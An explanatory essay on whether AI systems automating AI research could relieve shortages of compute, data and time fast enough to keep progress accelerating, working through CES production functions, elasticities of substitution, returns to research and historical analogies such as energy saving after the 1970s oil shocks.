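# Would automated AI research remove its own bottlenecks during takeoff?

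## What limits AI research and the argument that AI would remove the limits

In automated AI research, AI systems do most or all of the work that human researchers did: proposing ideas, writing code, running tests and deciding what to try next. The leading AI companies are trying to bring this about, and AI systems already write most of their code. If the companies succeed, far more thinking will go into research than ever before, but the supply of computer chips, data and time will not automatically grow with it. Some writers expect the AI systems to work on relieving whatever shortage is most severe, so that no shortage lasts. Critics doubt that more thinking can make up for the other things research needs, or that it can do so quickly.

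### What one research cycle uses

Suppose a researcher suspects that a small change to a language model's design would let the model learn more from the same amount of training. The researcher will choose a direction, run experiments, and then check whether the results make sense. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, sees this pattern in much of modern science.

Forming a hypothesis, programming the test and interpreting the result are all cognitive labour, meaning the thinking, coding and planning that go into research. Either people or AI systems can supply it. AI systems need inference compute, the computing power that runs trained models, and more of it allows more AI researchers to run at once, or to run faster. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a rough estimate of how many in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. OpenAI can generate on the order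 of ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), and a model uses about half a million on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. That works out to the equivalent of twenty million human researchers. Chan and colleagues widen this to a range of two million to two hundred million, compared with the thousands of people who do the work at frontier companies now. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI researchers would need about as much compute to run as current systems.

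The researcher then trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and compares them. This takes experiment compute, the computing power used to test research ideas. A result on a small model may mislead, because the value of a design can depend on scale. For example, Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, has a large advantage at high training compute but a fairly small one at low training compute. So the researcher repeats the test on bigger models. The most expensive tests are near-frontier experiments, which are a large fraction of the size of the largest training runs.

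A change that survives testing goes into the next large training run along with many others. That run uses training compute (the computing power that trains a model for deployment) and data (the text, demonstrations and practice problems the model learns from). Every step also takes time, and adding staff does not always shorten it. A frontier training run can last three months or more.

AI research produces higher algorithmic efficiency, meaning that it takes less compute to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is equivalent to a factor of about 2.5 each year.

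Inference, experiments and training compete for largely the same chips, so a company that runs more AI researchers may have fewer chips left for their experiments. The binding input at a given moment is the one that is scarcest relative to need, so increasing it would speed research most. The binding input can change. For example, a company that is short of good researchers could make millions of copies of an AI researcher and then be short of chips instead.

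### Takeoff and the returns to research

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026) describe much the same period as the transition from human-level artificial general intelligence to superintelligence. Takeoff could take months or decades.

A software intelligence explosion is one fast version: AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, with the stock of chips fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, write the supply of AI labour as software quality, times the number of chips, times the calculations each chip can do. In a software intelligence explosion only software quality moves. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this case because a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost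 at once, whereas better hardware usually has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction. (Usage varies. Cunningham and colleagues keep "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, a mathematical extreme. Chan and colleagues mean years of progress in months or less.)

Each improvement gives the company a larger research workforce, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research, r, defined as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

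An example with invented numbers illustrates the threshold. AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of efficiency lets the company run twice as many systems. The first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 2, the second doubling needs about 1.4 times as much research as the first, but twice as many systems are working on it, so it takes about 8.5 months. If r is 0.5, the second doubling needs four times as much research, so it takes 24 months even with twice as many systems.

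| Returns to research | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Months for the first four doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | about 2.6 years |
| r = 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 years |
| r = 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15 years |

Chan and colleagues express this as an equation, dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ. Here A is software quality and E is effective research labour. β captures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises, and λ captures how much a larger workforce adds at any one time. r is λ divided by β. Under full automation E grows in step with A, and the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as A rises only if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being above 1. (The table takes λ to be 1. Another value would change how quickly the doublings shorten or lengthen, but not where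 the threshold lies.)

Chan and colleagues leave compute and data out of the equation for simplicity. An r above 1 therefore means that diminishing returns alone would not stop the loop, but a shortage of something else, such as compute or data, still could. Computational and physical limits must also eventually bring r down to 1 or below. Most estimates of r for AI research are centred above 1, but their margins of error often extend below it.

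### From Good to Aschenbrenner

The feedback loop is an old idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. His best-known passage, from which Davidson and colleagues build their own model, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

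Good's passage treats intelligence as the only input needed to produce more intelligence, leaving out experiments and chips. Later writers asked how much intelligence this process would produce. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* asks how fast a mind's cognitive ability would grow if the mind reinvested it in improving itself. Davidson and colleagues then added economists' standard concern about diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues state that Good's conclusion need not follow, because ideas may become harder to find or a scarce input may hold back the feedback loop.

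Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known recent version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he wrote that models able to automate AI research would be enough to start intense feedback loops, with automated engineers "solving all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything". Just before this, he remarked that robotics might take longer and that law and medicine might be slow to adopt AI, so the "bottlenecks" are obstacles between automated AI research and the automation of everything else, rather than shortages inside AI research.

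Aschenbrenner takes up those shortages in the next essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, and makes much weaker claims. He calls limited compute for experiments probably the most important bottleneck. His central guess is that a million times more research effort would speed up progress about tenfold, enough to fit a decade of algorithmic gains into a year. That is a large speedup, but it means that even a leading advocate of a fast takeoff expected scarce inputs to offset nearly all of the extra effort.

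### The frictions

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues name four frictions that work against the feedback loop. The paper has 22 authors, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

The first limit is diminishing returns. As the easy discoveries are used up, it takes more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress, and the added researchers may duplicate each other's work or fail to find parts of a problem that they can work on in parallel. Chan and colleagues think the evidence suggests that this would not prevent an intelligence explosion, though the data are limited and the models stylised. Unlike a shortage of chips or data, diminishing returns raise the amount of research that each further gain requires, so AI researchers could not remove them by obtaining a single scarce resource.

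Another friction is that the supply of compute for experiments, or of data for models, may grow too slowly. Chan and colleagues find the evidence on compute mixed. Much depends on whether useful experiments have to get bigger as frontier training runs do. They expect data to be a much greater constraint in some fields than in others. For example, an AI system can test a code change in moments, while a biologist may wait weeks for a noisy result.

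Some tasks are hard to automate, and research that depends on them would have to wait for people. The evidence on this bottleneck is indirect. Theoretical work shows that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle produce explosive growth despite this bottleneck, but nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they matter.

Finally, some processes are slow, especially training runs. A company might repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training a new one, or use efficiency gains to shorten its runs. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much either would help.

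They conclude that the feedback loop could overcome all these limits, but they call the evidence preliminary. It is also stronger on diminishing returns, for which there are at least published historical estimates, than on slow processes. The argument that AI could get around slow processes relies on workarounds that no one has tried at the necessary scale.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that the bottlenecks in AI research would be short-lived requires a longer argument than the claim that research could speed up despite them.

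1. At any time some input to AI research binds. This is close to a definition. It does allow for two inputs that are almost equally scarce, and then relieving one of them achieves little.

2. Automated researchers can move to the binding input quickly, and someone has reason to move them. A human expert on training data would need years to become an expert on chip design. Aschenbrenner's essay points out that a company could teach one AI researcher and then make copies. As for the motive, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds it into a growth model, in which labour and compute go wherever they add most to research output, as they would inside a profit-maximising AI developer. Real companies will do worse than that. They have to find out which input is scarce, and the factories that make their chips usually belong to someone else.

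3. Research on an input raises its effective supply, meaning the amount of AI research that the existing stock can support. A method that halves the compute an experiment needs will double the effective supply of experiment compute without a single new chip. Elapsed time is more awkward. Researchers cannot lengthen the day, though they may find a way to skip a step.

4. Research does this fast enough to keep overall progress accelerating, and does it for every essential input in turn. An essential input is one that no quantity of the others can replace.

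If all four premises hold, bottlenecks in AI research are transient.

Most of the dispute concerns the speed in the last premise and the word "every". The model of Cunningham and colleagues shows why a single bottleneck could be enough to prevent acceleration. It divides the feedback loop into links and gives each an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input. The loop's strength is the product of these elasticities. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 1% more capable, but a 1% gain in capability speeds up new discoveries by only 0.2%, because the AI researchers are waiting for experiments. The loop's strength is then 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. Past discoveries also have a direct effect on the rate of new ones, which can be positive or negative in growth terms. For progress to keep accelerating with outside inputs fixed, the loop's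 strength plus this direct effect must exceed 1. Raising the first elasticity would help, but it would have to become several times larger to make up for the second.

One can reject the fourth premise and still expect a very fast takeoff. Aschenbrenner argues that even if diminishing returns kept the loop from becoming self-sustaining, the one-off jump from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of a hundred million might bring efficiency gains of many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Progress would surge and then slow. Evidence for a large speed-up is therefore not enough to show that bottlenecks are temporary.

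### Transient, shifting and hard bottlenecks

A transient bottleneck is a limit that research relieves fast enough for overall progress to keep accelerating. Training data for mathematics and programming may be an example. Models once depended heavily on human writing, the supply of which grows slowly. Developers now also have models attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. Chan and colleagues credit this method for much of the recent progress in both subjects.

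A bottleneck shifts when research relieves one limit on progress and another input becomes the limit. Aschenbrenner gives the textbook example from economics, in which automating 70% of a job soon makes the remaining 30% the constraint. For example, if a ten-week project consists of seven weeks of coding and three weeks of decisions that only a person can make, AI systems that reduce the coding time to zero would shorten the project to three weeks. That is a little over three times as fast, and better coding systems could not speed it up further.

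A hard bottleneck is a limit that research cannot relieve during the takeoff period being considered. New chip factories take years to build, so a shortage that only new factories could end would be a hard bottleneck in a twelve-month takeoff. The same shortage might be temporary in a fifteen-year takeoff. Other limits would apply however long the takeoff lasted, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and physical machines have a maximum speed.

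## How far research can speed up with a fixed supply of compute

Experiment compute is an obvious candidate for a hard bottleneck in a short takeoff, because new chips take years to arrive and AI researchers cannot find out which ideas work without testing them. Tom Davidson states this objection before replying to it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). According to the objection, AI researchers could make better use of each chip for a while, but once they were running experiments as well as possible, more researchers would achieve little. New ideas would also get harder to find, so each one would take more experiments than the last. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would then slow down.

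In the simplest case to analyse, nobody finds a way to get more research out of the same chips, and only the amount of thinking changes.

### The ceiling

Economists often use a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function to describe how output depends on two inputs. For AI research it looks like this:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is cognitive labour. All three equal 1 today, so a Y of 5 means five times today's pace. The weight on compute, α, is between 0 and 1. At today's mix of compute and labour, 1% more compute raises the pace by about α%, and 1% more labour raises it by about (1−α)%.

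The exponent ρ equals (σ−1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily one input can replace the other. Economists can infer σ from how firms respond to prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and a firm responds by using 0.7% more compute per worker, σ is 0.7. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The function assumes that σ stays the same however lopsided the mix of inputs becomes.

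When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks as L grows. At ρ = −0.2, a hundred times more labour makes L^ρ about 0.4, and a million times more makes it about 0.06. As L grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero and the pace of research approaches a ceiling of [αK^ρ]^(1/ρ), which simplifies to α^(1/ρ) × K. With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace.

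The table gives the pace for several values of σ, with α at 0.5 and compute fixed.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | about 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

The rows are fairly close together with ten times the labour, but differ by a factor of 500 with a million times. Aschenbrenner's guess that a million times more research effort would speed up progress about tenfold corresponds to a ρ of about −0.3. In this model, that speed-up is already close to the maximum, and a further million-fold increase in effort would add almost nothing.

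### An estimate borrowed from manufacturing

Davidson was replying to *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. The essay argues that if experiments and insight are complements, acceleration through software alone can last only until compute runs short. Further acceleration then requires the physical work of obtaining more chips.

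How soon this happens depends on σ. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used one for American manufacturing. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) used data on individual factories to estimate how easily the whole sector substitutes between capital and labour. The estimate, an elasticity of about 0.7, counts both changes within factories and shifts of production between them. Epoch AI concluded that an elasticity this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

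The published version of the manufacturing study, Oberfield and Raval (2021), lowers the estimate to between 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, that range puts the ceiling between two and five times today's pace. Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, in *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function?*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 once they corrected for publication bias and weak methods. In the formula above, 0.9 gives a ceiling of about 500 times today's pace and 0.3 gives about 1.3 times. Elasticities borrowed from studies of capital and labour can therefore support almost any conclusion about how far AI research can speed up.

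Of the kinds of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, both at about three to four times a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though, as Epoch AI acknowledges, it does not show whether labour could replace them. Epoch AI adds that decades of better programming tools had not set off an explosion of scientific progress. That observation is now dated, because the share of approved code at Anthropic that AI systems write rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues.

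Epoch AI thought a software explosion unlikely, but allowed that AI research might be an unusual case with a σ of 1 or more.

### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

One of Davidson's objections in the Forethought note is that estimates of σ are being extrapolated too far. Studies of σ typically cover settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. A software explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the CES function over such a range. Economists chose the function largely because its mathematics is convenient.

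Most estimates also cover short-run effects, such as how next year's output responds to extra workers. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks, which would bring σ close to 1. This assumes that AI research can be done with much less compute, which critics doubt.

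Another objection is that the estimates count workers but ignore how smart they are or how fast they think. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That guess covers only quality within the human range, but it suggests that quality has a large effect that headcount doesn't capture. Better labour does not by itself remove the limit on research speed, because the CES function imposes the same limit even on infinitely good labour. To remove it, better researchers would have to change the relationship between the inputs, for example by choosing experiments so well that they needed fewer of them.

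Davidson puts more weight on the top speeds that the estimates imply. He was told that economists' values of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which means that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress by between 2 and 100 times. He finds a top speed below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times fairly implausible, which would rule out nearly all of the borrowed values. He bases these judgements on his own thinking and on asking AI researchers what one could do with abundant labour, such as design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. A sceptic could accept a low top speed, and Davidson admits that this reply deserves exploring. He also infers the elasticity from a belief about the top speed, although the elasticity was supposed to be used to estimate the top speed.

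His last argument is that AI research can take several routes. A company could improve the software that lets a model use tools, or have its models generate training data, or learn from small experiments. The compute objection needs every route to be short of compute, whereas a takeoff needs only one that is not. (He also argues that experiments become cheaper as software improves, which would mean that the supply of experiments was never fixed.)

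Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute would not slow the early stages of an explosion much, but it could once labour had grown 100,000-fold or more. Although he is the main critic of the compute objection, he puts the chance of an explosion despite limited compute at only 10% to 40%. An explosion here means at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

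### Whether today's mix is balanced

The ceilings in the table all assume that α is 0.5, meaning that extra labour and extra compute are equally useful today. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to this assumption. He imagines a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, who thinks ten times slower than a normal person. Someone there could apply the same formula, with the same α and ρ, and conclude that no number of better researchers could speed up progress more than sixfold. That conclusion would be absurd, since our world progresses far more than six times faster than theirs. The formula gives a sensible answer only if we already know which input is scarce.

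The ceiling depends heavily on which input is currently scarcer. If ρ stays at −0.4 but labour is scarcer, so that 1% more compute raises the pace of research by only 0.2%, the ceiling is 56 times today's pace instead of 6. If compute is scarcer, so that 1% more of it raises the pace by 0.8%, the ceiling is only 1.7 times today's pace.

There is little evidence on the actual balance between compute and labour. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits five decades of AI progress with a compute weight of 0.2 and a labour weight of 0.8. But it uses the Cobb–Douglas function (CES with σ = 1), which assumes there is no ceiling. Spending suggests a lower weight for labour. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals its weight in the production function. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make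 up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute accounted for all the rest, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 would be about 2.8.

Greenblatt also argues from history that compute and labour are not strong complements in AI research. The compute available for AI experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and the labour by perhaps three or four. If the two were strong complements, adding more of one should by now help very little, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but neither has happened.

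Davidson accepted much of this as an argument against a very low σ. But he defended the equal weights, arguing that neither input can be close to useless when companies pay top researchers enormous salaries and those researchers keep asking for more chips. He added that the historical argument is much weaker if near-frontier experiments are the input that matters. Compute has grown enormously, but so have the largest training runs, so a company today may be able to run no more experiments near that size than it could ten years ago.

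### From a faster pace to an explosion

The CES function gives the pace of research at one moment, for a given amount of labour and compute. In a software intelligence explosion, labour grows as research succeeds. Models like Jones's 1995 growth model track this feedback over time. Chan and colleagues take their equation for A and E from that model.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works through a version with compute held constant. The amount of AI labour is the stock of compute, C, multiplied by software efficiency, A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

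dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

where δ is a constant, and λ (the gain from a larger workforce) and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) are as before. Progress again accelerates if λ is greater than β. A fixed C makes every stage slower or faster by the same factor, but it never imposes a ceiling. (Because A measures efficiency, the model describes more AI researchers rather than smarter ones. The paper treats it as something of a lower bound for this reason.)

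The equation gives no ceiling because it leaves out experiments. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the same equation and warns that it overstates the case for an explosion if experiments matter and better software does not greatly reduce the compute they need. Adding experiment compute as another multiplied term would amount to assuming that σ is 1.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) use the CES function to calculate research effort at each moment from compute and labour, and Jones's equation to calculate progress from that effort. They assume that AI systems can fully replace human researchers and that only software improves. Under these assumptions, whether growth becomes explosive depends on σ.

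| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion | In terms of returns to research, r |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β | r above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | (1−α) × λ > β | r above 1/(1−α), or 2 if α is 0.5 |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 | no positive value of r is enough |

In the top row, AI labour can eventually replace compute, so compute no longer matters. In the middle row, compute still matters, and growth in labour contributes only in proportion to labour's weight. In the bottom row, research effort cannot rise above the CES ceiling, so progress could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

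The middle row shows how much even a mild dependence on compute can matter. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. But if σ is 1 and compute has a weight of 0.5, r has to exceed 2, and all of these estimates are too low. With a compute weight of 0.2, the threshold is 1.25, and most of the range is above it. Davidson considers the returns comfortably high enough when σ is 1, so he must be assuming higher returns or a smaller role for compute.

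Progress can still accelerate temporarily when σ is below 1. It speeds up as long as labour's current weight exceeds 1/r, and that weight falls as labour becomes abundant. If σ is 0.7, r is 3 and the two inputs start with equal weights, the growth rate would rise until efficiency had improved about fivefold, and then fall. This fits Epoch AI's claim that the acceleration would end before a tenfold gain, though Davidson could not identify the source of that figure. If σ were instead about 0.83 (ρ = −0.2), the acceleration would last until efficiency had improved 32-fold.

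### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu also made the first attempt to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 firm-years (one company in one year). If companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute, then

ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

and the slope of the line is σ. A separate constant for each company allows for lasting differences between them. The estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had responded by buying so much more of it that its share of their spending went up.

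Their second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. This adds a term for training compute to the regression and changes the estimate of σ to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements. The result reversed because the largest training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and companies spent more on them anyway.

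| Sample or method | σ using total research compute | σ using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The estimates in the right-hand column rest on a weak assumption, even though they look consistent. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Because the ratio is fixed, the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure, never changes in their data. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong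 as a result. The ratio is also doubtful, because Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion of research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models.

The left-hand column depends on how one prices compute. Better software lets a chip do more research for the same rent, so the effective price of compute fell faster than the rental price. In a rough recalculation, Whitfill and Wu assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months. The companies' shift towards compute then looks like a response to a much larger fall in price, and σ drops to 0.89. They call the adjusted results qualitatively similar, but the adjustment moves σ from above 1 to below it, and that threshold decides whether an explosion is possible. The standard error is about 0.10, so the true value could easily be 1 or slightly more. Taken literally,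 0.89 implies that, with equal weights, research could speed up to more than 300 times today's pace before compute stopped it.

In their later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu call these findings inconclusive. They propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure how much progress each team makes. Since that would be expensive, a company could instead vary the amount of AI labour rather than human labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

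The survey would be the cheapest option, but a doubling is too small a change to settle the question. With equal weights, doubling the researchers alone raises the pace of research by 41% if σ is 1 and by 38% if ρ is −0.4. Few managers could tell those gains apart, yet σ = 1 implies no ceiling on the pace, while ρ = −0.4 implies a ceiling of six times the current pace. An informative experiment would have to give some teams perhaps a hundred times as much labour as others with the same compute, which companies could do only with AI researchers.

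## What changes when research is directed at the scarce input

The CES function has a ceiling because the supply of experiments stays fixed while cognitive labour grows. But AI researchers can look for ways to reduce the compute each experiment needs, so that the same chips can run more experiments. The ceiling rises in proportion to the number of experiments.

### Why effort would move to experiments

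With ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, the ceiling is 32 times today's pace. Suppose automation multiplies cognitive labour by a thousand while the number of experiments stays the same. The company then considers which input to increase tenfold next.

| Cognitive labour | Experiments | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | about 15 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 60 |

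After the thousandfold rise in labour, another tenfold increase in labour raises the pace by half, while a tenfold increase in experiments raises it sixfold. Likewise, 1% more labour raises the pace by 0.2% and 1% more experiments raises it by 0.8%. Before automation, the company would have had no reason to prefer one over the other, since a tenfold increase in either would have multiplied the pace by 2.8.

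Economists use the term directed technical change for the idea that innovators learn to save whichever input is most profitable to save. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, separates two incentives. Scarcity makes an input expensive, so an invention that makes the input more productive is worth more per unit (the price effect). But the invention also has fewer units to improve (the market size effect). The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines which effect is stronger.

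Suppose the supply of one input halves relative to the other. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, the scarce input's relative price quadruples, so relative spending on it doubles, as does the relative value of a 1% saving in its use. If σ is 2, the relative price rises by only about 41% and relative spending falls, because buyers switch to the other input. Innovation therefore shifts toward the scarce input when the two are complements and toward the abundant one when they are substitutes.

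This complicates the compute objection because, if labour and experiments are strong complements, the ceiling is low but a company also has a strong reason to raise it. After a thousandfold rise in labour, a 1% gain in experiments is worth 4 times as much as a 1% gain in labour if ρ is −0.2, and 16 times as much if ρ is −0.4.

AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected effort to move in this way. They predicted that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour, but thought that AI systems could get significantly more insight from the same compute, for example by designing better experiments, running smaller ones and choosing projects more carefully. Overall, they guessed that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. That range is wide, and they were imagining a situation none of them had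 seen, but it does not suggest that they thought the supply of useful experiments was fixed.

### Energy after the oil shocks

The oil shocks of the 1970s, which suddenly made fossil fuel much more expensive, provide a historical test. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2012), in *Energy-Saving Technical Change*, used annual American data from 1949 to 2009 to estimate how easily capital and labour could replace fossil energy. Their estimate of σ was 0.004, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over a year or so, firms needed almost the same amount of energy for each unit of output, whatever the price of energy.

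They then worked out how fast the economy had learned to save each input. They needed a production function to do this, because the data contain only quantities and prices. An elasticity of 0.8 gave absurd results, with energy-saving technology improving by more than 50,000% between 1980 and 1998 and then collapsing. An elasticity near zero gave a smooth series, and its growth changed with the price of fuel.

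| Period | Price of fossil fuel | Yearly growth in energy-saving technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1949–1973 | Falling | 0.15% |
| 1973–1981 | Much higher after the first shock | 3.69% |
| 1982–1998 | Falling | 1.80% |
| Late 1990s–2009 | Rising | 2.35% |

Energy could not be replaced in the short run, but innovators found ways to use less of it once it became expensive. In a later paper, *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), the same economists conclude that this response makes energy and the other inputs significantly substitutable in the long run, so consumption could keep growing even if energy prices rose forever.

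When σ is close to zero, the measure of energy-saving technology is almost the same as output per unit of fossil energy, so it would also rise if energy-intensive factories moved abroad. The timing still fits a response to prices, since its growth sped up and slowed down with the price of fuel more than once.

The response was also slow. From 1973 to 2009, energy-saving technology grew by 2.44% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 29 years. Technology that saves capital and labour improved more slowly over the same period. On average, an extra percentage point of yearly growth in capital- and labour-saving technology went with 1.23 points less growth in energy-saving technology. Hassler and colleagues interpret this trade-off as the result of moving a limited amount of research from one problem to another.

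*Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021) models this trade-off. A fixed stock of researchers can improve either energy use or the use of capital and labour. The economy eventually settles on a split at which both effective inputs (quantity multiplied by efficiency) grow at the same rate, so neither stays scarce relative to the other. This happens even though the elasticity of substitution, σ, is only 0.02 at any moment and the physical supply of fuel keeps shrinking.

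AI research differs from the oil case in two ways. Automation would enlarge the research workforce, so working on experiments would take less away from other work. Research would also improve the AI researchers themselves, so each advance could speed up the next. The oil case therefore supports the claim that research can ease the shortage of an input, but it has little bearing on whether this could happen fast enough to keep progress accelerating.

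### Why substitution is easier in the long run

Jones attributes the higher long-run elasticities to the time firms need to find methods that suit a new mix of inputs. This explanation, which Davidson uses in the Forethought note, also depends on invention.

Suppose the existing research method uses one unit of labour and one unit of experiment compute to produce each result. A company with twenty units of labour and one of compute gets only one result, and the other nineteen units of labour add nothing. A new method then uses ten units of labour to plan each test carefully and only half a unit of compute to run it, so the same company gets two results. Labour and compute are perfect complements within each method, but the company has substituted labour for compute by changing methods.

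Davidson gives a toy example of the extreme case, in which an infinite number of AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and need no experiment compute. He doesn't think this is feasible, and running the AI researchers would take far more chips than their arithmetic saved. The example shows only that a fixed ceiling cannot be correct for every conceivable amount of labour.

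In a real company, developing a new research method also takes research. The company has to find out whether carefully planned small experiments give reliable answers, which may require large experiments for comparison. AI researchers who think quickly could propose new methods within days, but they might then have to wait for the scarce experiments needed to validate them.

A long-run elasticity already includes the gains from inventing better methods, so a model that adds those inventions separately should use the short-run elasticity to avoid counting them twice. Hassler and colleagues do this for energy, combining an elasticity close to zero with explicitly modeled research on saving fuel.

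### A model with two efficiencies

Whitfill and Wu found that when σ is below 1, a software intelligence explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In their main model, better software lets a company run more AI researchers but not more experiments.

A commenter on the forum version of their paper objected to this. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, so both inputs to research double. Davidson makes the same point in the Forethought note. Another commenter expected efficiency to improve less for experiments than for AI researchers. The first commenter then proposed a separate equation for each efficiency.

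With A_exp for the efficiency of experiments and A_lab for the efficiency of AI labour, the equations are:

dA_exp/dt = (A_exp)^φ_exp × F^λ

dA_lab/dt = (A_lab)^φ_lab × F^λ

F is research effort, a CES function of the effective amounts of experiments and labour. The stocks of chips for experiments and for AI researchers are fixed, so F can grow only if A_exp or A_lab grows.

In the earlier notation, φ is 1 − β. With constant research effort, efficiency improves by the same percentage every year if φ is 1. If φ is 0.5, that percentage halves by the time efficiency has quadrupled, and if φ is above 1, it rises over time.

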